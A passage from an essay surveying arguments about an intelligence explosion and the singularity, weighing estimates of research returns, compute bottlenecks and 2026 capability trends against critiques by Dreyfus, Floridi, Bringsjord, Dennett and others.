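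Thorstad is right that the research effort needed for each doubling of transistors rose eighteen-fold, but this doesn't establish his conclusion, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional *unit*. By 2014 a doubling added about two million times as many transistors as in 1971, so the effort per added transistor, and with it the recalcitrance of hardware, had fallen roughly 100,000-fold. Thorstad's criticism succeeds only if intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware, which again depends on how one measures intelligence. Bostrom hasn't shown that intelligence keeps pace with hardware, so his model only illustrates what could happen under certain assumptions.

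### More researchers against harder problems

Since Thorstad wrote, economists and AI researchers have tried to measure whether automated researchers could overcome diminishing returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review this work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can deploy an improved AI system almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years to manufacture.

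The most important quantity is the "returns to research effort", or *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is more than 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year, all the extra researchers are useful, and nothing else holds them back.

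| *r* | Months needed for each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the last one, where progress accelerates. Thorstad's evidence that research productivity is falling is therefore compatible with an explosion, and he would also need to show that *r* is below 1 or soon will be. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

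These figures are the best answer so far to Thorstad's demand for evidence, but they come from limited data about work that people did. Nobody knows whether *r* would stay above 1 through many more doublings, once the easiest ideas are gone. Thorstad found the same weakness in the Turing example. The calculation also assumes full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage before that, when only people can do some of the tasks. In this model, better technology both makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters for Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, because if the part that machines can't speed up falls from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the maximum gain rises from ten times to a hundred.

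*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that could run short, including training data, chips for training new models and chips for running the AI researchers. Economists have looked most closely at the chips needed for experiments. If every new idea needs a large test and a company can run only ten a month, a million AI researchers could still test only ten ideas in that time. But extra researchers would speed up progress if they could choose better ideas or learn as much from small tests.

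Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup>*F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is computing power for research, *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* measures how much harder or easier ideas become to find, and *λ* accounts for researchers interfering with each other's work. The function *F* combines computing power and labour, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other.

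If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and an explosion needs only *φ* + *λ* > 1. If *σ* is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require *φ* > 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. Whitfill and Wu think *φ* > 1 is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

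Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured by raw computing power, *σ* came out at 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. But the largest models grew so much that the cost of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead, *σ* came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

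The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit their second estimate could be "badly wrong" if this ratio changed much over time. So Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks remains reasonable, but nobody has shown that this bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion.

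The time it takes to test ideas could also limit self-improvement. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models research as choosing which hypothesis to test, when every test takes the same time. An ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, while a perfect one always picks the best, so the perfect researcher can be at most ten times faster, however rare good hypotheses are. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as on a computer.

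The limit of ten depends on how often the ordinary researcher is assumed to pick the best hypothesis. If that were only 1% of the time, the limit would be a hundred. The model also doesn't account for designing a quicker test or one that settles several questions at once. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could develop new medicines or materials in a few days, since the superintelligence would have to wait for the experiments. AI research has much shorter waits, though Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can still take three months or more.

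### The pace of progress in 2026

Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had been growing exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a good candidate. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. It measures performance directly, in hours, so it avoids the mistake of using transistor counts as a measure of intelligence. But a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard, and METR's tasks are largely in software.

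Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. That jump equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and it beat the trend. A steady rise in points is linear, while METR's measure of the same kind of system grows exponentially. The two results are compatible because they use different scales, and we can't tell from either how fast intelligence itself is growing.

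AI systems also do much more of the work of building AI than they used to. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human oversight, and by August it did 26%. This is the beginning of the process Good described, and Chan and colleagues expect much more of it over the next few years.

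*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had not yet found a significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model did better than the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

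Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks helps explain this. If AI finished the other 12% of the work instantly and people were no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 14% faster. The same calculation for Anthropic's 26% gives a speedup of about 35%. These figures are rough, since code changes differ in size and AI also helps people with the work they still do. But they show how AI can write most of a company's code without making its research several times faster.

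A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This may reflect a real change since October. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without making each round of progress faster than the last.

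A self-improvement loop can sustain itself only if AI's contribution is large enough to keep progress accelerating when nothing else increases. In 2026 almost everything else was increasing too, as companies spent far more on chips, data and researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that this spending was a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan and Apollo projects combined. Growth in these inputs could keep capabilities doubling at a fast, steady rate even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

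A doubling time that keeps getting shorter would be better evidence. There is some sign of this, since METR had estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. But during that period developers changed their training methods and spent more, and METR changed its tasks, so AI research by AI may not be the cause of the shorter doubling time. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

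To separate the effect of self-improvement from the effect of spending, researchers would need to know how much progress a company makes when its staff and chips stay the same and only the AI systems that do its research improve. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running these AI systems, because outsiders can't estimate *r* well without those figures.

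## The singularity as a forecast and as a belief

Kurzweil predicted a date for the singularity from historical trends, long before anyone could measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Several critics object to this method, or to people's confidence in its results, without arguing that machines can never reach the human level.

### From chips to a law of history

Kurzweil sees the growth of computing power per dollar as one case of his law of accelerating returns, and he dates the singularity by extending the curve. This assumes that machines with enough computing power will match human intelligence and then surpass it. (He expects brain research to supply the software, and he thinks the same law governs that research.)

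*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil takes this law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Ganascia objects that this treats a trend in chips as a law of history. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, describes one industry over several decades. Nothing in nature guarantees that it will continue, let alone that it applies to life and technology as a whole. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in *Software Immortals* (2012) that Gordon Moore said the singularity would never occur.

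Kurzweil's evidence for the wider law includes a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between them shrink towards the present, but this would happen on almost any such list, because people know recent events in more detail. For example, his list counts the computer and the personal computer as separate milestones.

Even real exponential growth can stop. Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L* (2015), borrows a joke from The Economist about turkeys. The average turkey's weight rose from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014, or about 1% a year. At that rate, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the Earth within 6,000. Floridi points out that many growth curves are S-shaped, nearly exponential at first and then flat.

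The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31. After ten they are at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and about 970. In *Yes, But*, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld (2015) adds that exponential growth looks like a revolution only once the numbers are large, and that limits usually set in around then.

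Kurzweil accepts that each method of computing follows an S-curve, although Floridi suspects that believers in the singularity find such curves blasphemous. Kurzweil relies on a new method to take over when the old one levels off. He counts five methods so far, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, but the four transitions between them are too few to establish a law. However, the shape of an S-curve doesn't show whether it will level off below human intelligence or far above it.

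Other critics dispute that faster hardware would bring greater intelligence. Steven Pinker said in 2008 that processing power is not "pixie dust". Bostrom estimated that if Moore's law holds, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching the human level. His estimate assumes that speed would double seven times, a 128-fold increase. Proudfoot objects that Moore made projections about chips, and she sees no reason to think that the speed of machine thought would keep pace. The history of ordinary processors supports her caution, since their transistor counts kept rising after the mid-2000s but their clock speeds almost stopped rising.

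Pinker's remark has held up less well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models make steadily fewer errors in predicting text as developers use more computing power and data. The improvement also depended on engineers inventing the transformer, and predicting text better isn't the same as being more intelligent. We can't predict the date of a singularity from the growth in hardware, but that growth is better evidence of growing machine ability than it seemed in 2008.

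### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus objected to extrapolating from early successes. He called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat a first success as a step on a path to the goal, when the path may end well short of it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to a man near the top of a tree who is trying to reach the moon. The mistake is tempting because climbing does bring him closer.

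Bar-Hillel's example was machine translation, which he had worked on. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so "pen" must mean a playpen. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. He argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", and that even this wouldn't be enough, because people can infer endlessly many further facts from those they know.

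Bar-Hillel also explained why progress in machine translation looked better than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain. The program seems to have done nearly all the work, but the remaining four words may be far harder to settle than the first sixteen. Bar-Hillel knew this mistake as the "80% fallacy".

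Dreyfus found the same pattern elsewhere in AI. One celebrated program found an elegant proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Pappus had found that proof around the year 300. The program's designer, Herbert Gelernter, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but it took decades longer than that.

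So the diagnosis was right about the programs of the time. But a success is stronger evidence of progress toward human-level AI if a dead end probably wouldn't have produced it. Suppose someone gives a line of research a 10% chance of leading to human-level AI, and thinks a dead end would have a 50% chance of stalling before each milestone. Reaching one milestone raises the 10% to 18%, and reaching five in a row raises it to 78%. The figures are invented, but they show why an argument against relying on the first step gets weaker with each further step.

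The milestones have to be hard, and the critics supplied some. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and called one of them "totally intractable" for digital computers. That area included translating natural language, solving riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns. He accepted such tasks as fair milestones but thought only an entirely different sort of machine could reach them. Language models have now done all three on digital computers, and they interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly.

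Dreyfus could answer that researchers succeeded by abandoning the approach he criticized. He had compared AI to alchemy, and noted that physicists did eventually make gold from lead, once they worked on the nucleus instead of the chemistry. Neural networks that learn from examples are a different approach from the hand-written rules he attacked. But if that is his answer, his objection was to one method, and it gives little reason to expect the present one to fail. It still has some force against people who argue that human-level machines must lead to superintelligence, since improvements may bring diminishing returns.

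### Floridi's two churches

Floridi describes the debate about AI as a quarrel between two churches. His Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it could dominate humanity, and that people alive now have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. His "AItheists", among whom he counts Searle, reply that computers are only Turing machines, which only manipulate symbols and so cannot think. Floridi agrees that machines don't think, but says AItheists overlook how much these machines are changing people's lives.

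Floridi's best point is that something can be logically possible without being likely. The idea that a superintelligence could develop contains no contradiction, but neither does the idea that an unknown relative has just died and left you ten million dollars. In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to see. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe in it. He also recalls a colleague who argued that people should take the singularity seriously because they had once wrongly thought flying impossible. Floridi answered that the same reasoning would support taking immortality seriously.

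These replies work against anyone who relies on bare possibility. Chalmers doesn't, since he argues that evolution has already produced intelligence once and that people should be able to reproduce what brains do. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect a teapot in space. Floridi considers true AI "utterly implausible", mainly because people understand too little about intelligence to know how to build it. But farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and developers train language models without knowing in advance how the models will work internally.

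Floridi also says that belief in the singularity is irrefutable, as all faiths are. This is true of the vaguer versions, but a prediction with a date is easy to refute once the date has passed.

### Faith, gnosis and urban legend

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-author make the charge of faith more precise. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, consider claims about momentous things that nobody has yet seen. A rationalist accepts such a claim only with a proof or a very clear argument, and an empiricist only after perceiving the thing directly. A fideist accepts it without evidence, or even against the evidence. Their argument runs:

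1. Nobody has a good argument that the singularity will come.
2. Nobody has perceived it, and what people do perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine meant to use language.
3. So people who believe in the singularity are fideists.
4. Fideism has no place in science and engineering.

The argument leaves out ordinary forecasting. Seismologists use partial evidence to estimate the chance of a major earthquake in California over the next thirty years, though they can't observe it in advance or prove that it will happen. Vinge replied similarly that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics and that people should work out several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Bringsjord's charge is fair against someone who is certain of the singularity, but not against someone who gives it a 30% chance and can explain why.

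The remark about toddlers was reasonable in 2011. Language models now converse far better than any toddler, so by the same empiricist standard, observation has begun to support the prediction.

In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord also called belief in the singularity "logically brittle". He classed systems by what they can compute and argued that a machine at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend on this kind of level. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice, yet Einstein was far more intelligent than a mouse, and nothing suggests that he was near the upper limit. He added that a Turing-level machine might build a more powerful one by using physical processes outside itself, if nature contains any that no Turing machine can match.

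Other critics compare the singularity with particular religions. Many followers of Gnosticism, a family of religious movements in the first centuries AD, believed that a lesser god had made a flawed material world, that the human spirit was trapped in it, and that secret knowledge could set the spirit free. Ganascia sees the same pattern in the singularity, where the mind can leave the body and a coming break in history will repair a defective nature. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the singularity instead to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and notes that other attitudes to robots and AI are common in Japan.

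The gnostic comparison fits Kurzweil, who hopes to live on as software. It fits Good's argument much less well, since that argument doesn't require anyone to leave their body. The comparison is imperfect even for Kurzweil, because he wants better hardware, while the gnostics wanted to escape matter altogether.

A religious origin doesn't make a claim false. The Big Bang theory turned out to be right, although one of its founders, Georges Lemaître, was a priest and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked it partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. Comparisons with religion can still give us reason to put less weight on believers' confidence. If people expect the singularity because they fear death, the number of clever people who expect it is weak evidence that it will happen. Floridi jokes that Kurzweil chose 2029 for human-level AI because it comes after his eightieth birthday,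 but even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the date is wrong.

Proudfoot's critique is stronger because she argues against the doctrine as well as noting its resemblance to religion. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern, so anything with the same pattern is the same person. Suppose engineers start two copies of Ann after her death, one on the internet and one in a robot on a distant planet. If both copies are Ann, they are the same person, even though they are in different places and having different experiences. Running only one copy would avoid this situation but not the logical problem, because a second copy would have had an equal claim to be Ann. The argument counts against the promise of immortality but not against the intelligence explosion.

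Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that ridicule such as "rapture of the nerds" discredits the whole debate without answering any argument. He separates careful hypotheses from the "pulp" singularity of films, in which machines hate people and rise up against them. He says critics often attack the film plot, though serious authors worry about machines that are indifferent to people.

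In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), Dennett argues that the story has the marks of an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and an enjoyably frightening ending, and that it distracts people from a more immediate danger. People are giving one task after another to machines that don't understand what they are doing, and each step makes sense at the time. If a diagnostic program is more reliable than doctors, for example, a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. People may come to trust machines far beyond their competence and lose the skills to do without them.

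A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives him some support. It covered colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from about 28% before the centres introduced it to 22% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall.

The danger of depending on machines doesn't make the singularity a distraction. When Dennett raised a similar worry about the internet, Chalmers replied that one topic can matter more than another without making the other unimportant. Even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. Dependence would also make a superintelligent machine more dangerous, since people who had lost their own skills would find it harder to notice its mistakes.

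### Predictions on both sides

Critics often cite AI researchers' failed predictions. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* cites Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 reportedly expected AGI in three to eight years. It presents Vinge and Kurzweil as their successors. It also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who said that AI was producing better specialised systems but was not moving towards general AI.

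Kurzweil's record is mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. But Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, and they judged more than half false.

His best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that none would. Under their rules, three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. That is a much harder test than the five-minute chats in which GPT-4.5 fooled most judges.

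Floridi also made a bet. He promised to eat a plateful of aubergines, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. None did. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, and that this would remain so for "any realistically foreseeable future".

| Prediction | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Missed, though his outer limit of 2030 for the singularity is still open |
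| Kurzweil: a machine passes a strict Turing test by 2029 | Open; models have passed shorter tests |
| Kurzweil: the singularity around 2045 | Open |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no imaginable program will understand "pen" in his story | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel (1962): fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified people | Wrong for many kinds of text |
| Dreyfus, 1965: Simon's forecasts for 1967 will fail | Right about chess, which took until 1997 |
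| Dreyfus, 1965: the limit of what digital computers can do "is near" | Wrong |
| Floridi, 2015: no Loebner gold medal before July 2018 | Right |
| Floridi, 2022: no AI will pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future | Wrong for five-minute tests within three years |
| Naam, quoted by Popular Science: AI is not moving towards generality | Wrong; one model can now translate, write programs and help to prove theorems |

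These predictions are famous rather than representative, so they can't give a reliable accuracy rate. Still, the sceptics did best when they said that a particular thing wouldn't happen by a particular date, and worst when they said "never". Floridi could see that no program of 2015 was close to winning a gold medal. Knowing what no future program will be able to do requires a proof or a very good theory, and Bar-Hillel had only an example that the methods he knew couldn't handle.

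The enthusiasts' typical mistake was to expect things too soon. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and the mathematics that computers do in 2026 far exceeds what he had in mind. A forecast that comes true decades late has still failed, and anyone who invested on the strength of it would have lost money. But the late success also refutes a critic who called it impossible.

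Several of the critiques make no prediction that anyone could check. The science writer Michael Shermer (*In the Year 9595*, 2012) said the singularity is ten years away "and always will be", which no date could refute. The charges of fideism, gnosticism and urban legend describe how people believe, so they would be just as true or false if the singularity arrived tomorrow. Dreyfus deserves credit for naming tasks he thought digital computers would fail at, because others could then find out that he was wrong about them.

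Believers can avoid refutation in the same way. Sam Altman described the singularity as a slow change with no decisive moment. If that is what it is, one person can say that it has begun and another that it never will, and both can cite the same events as evidence.
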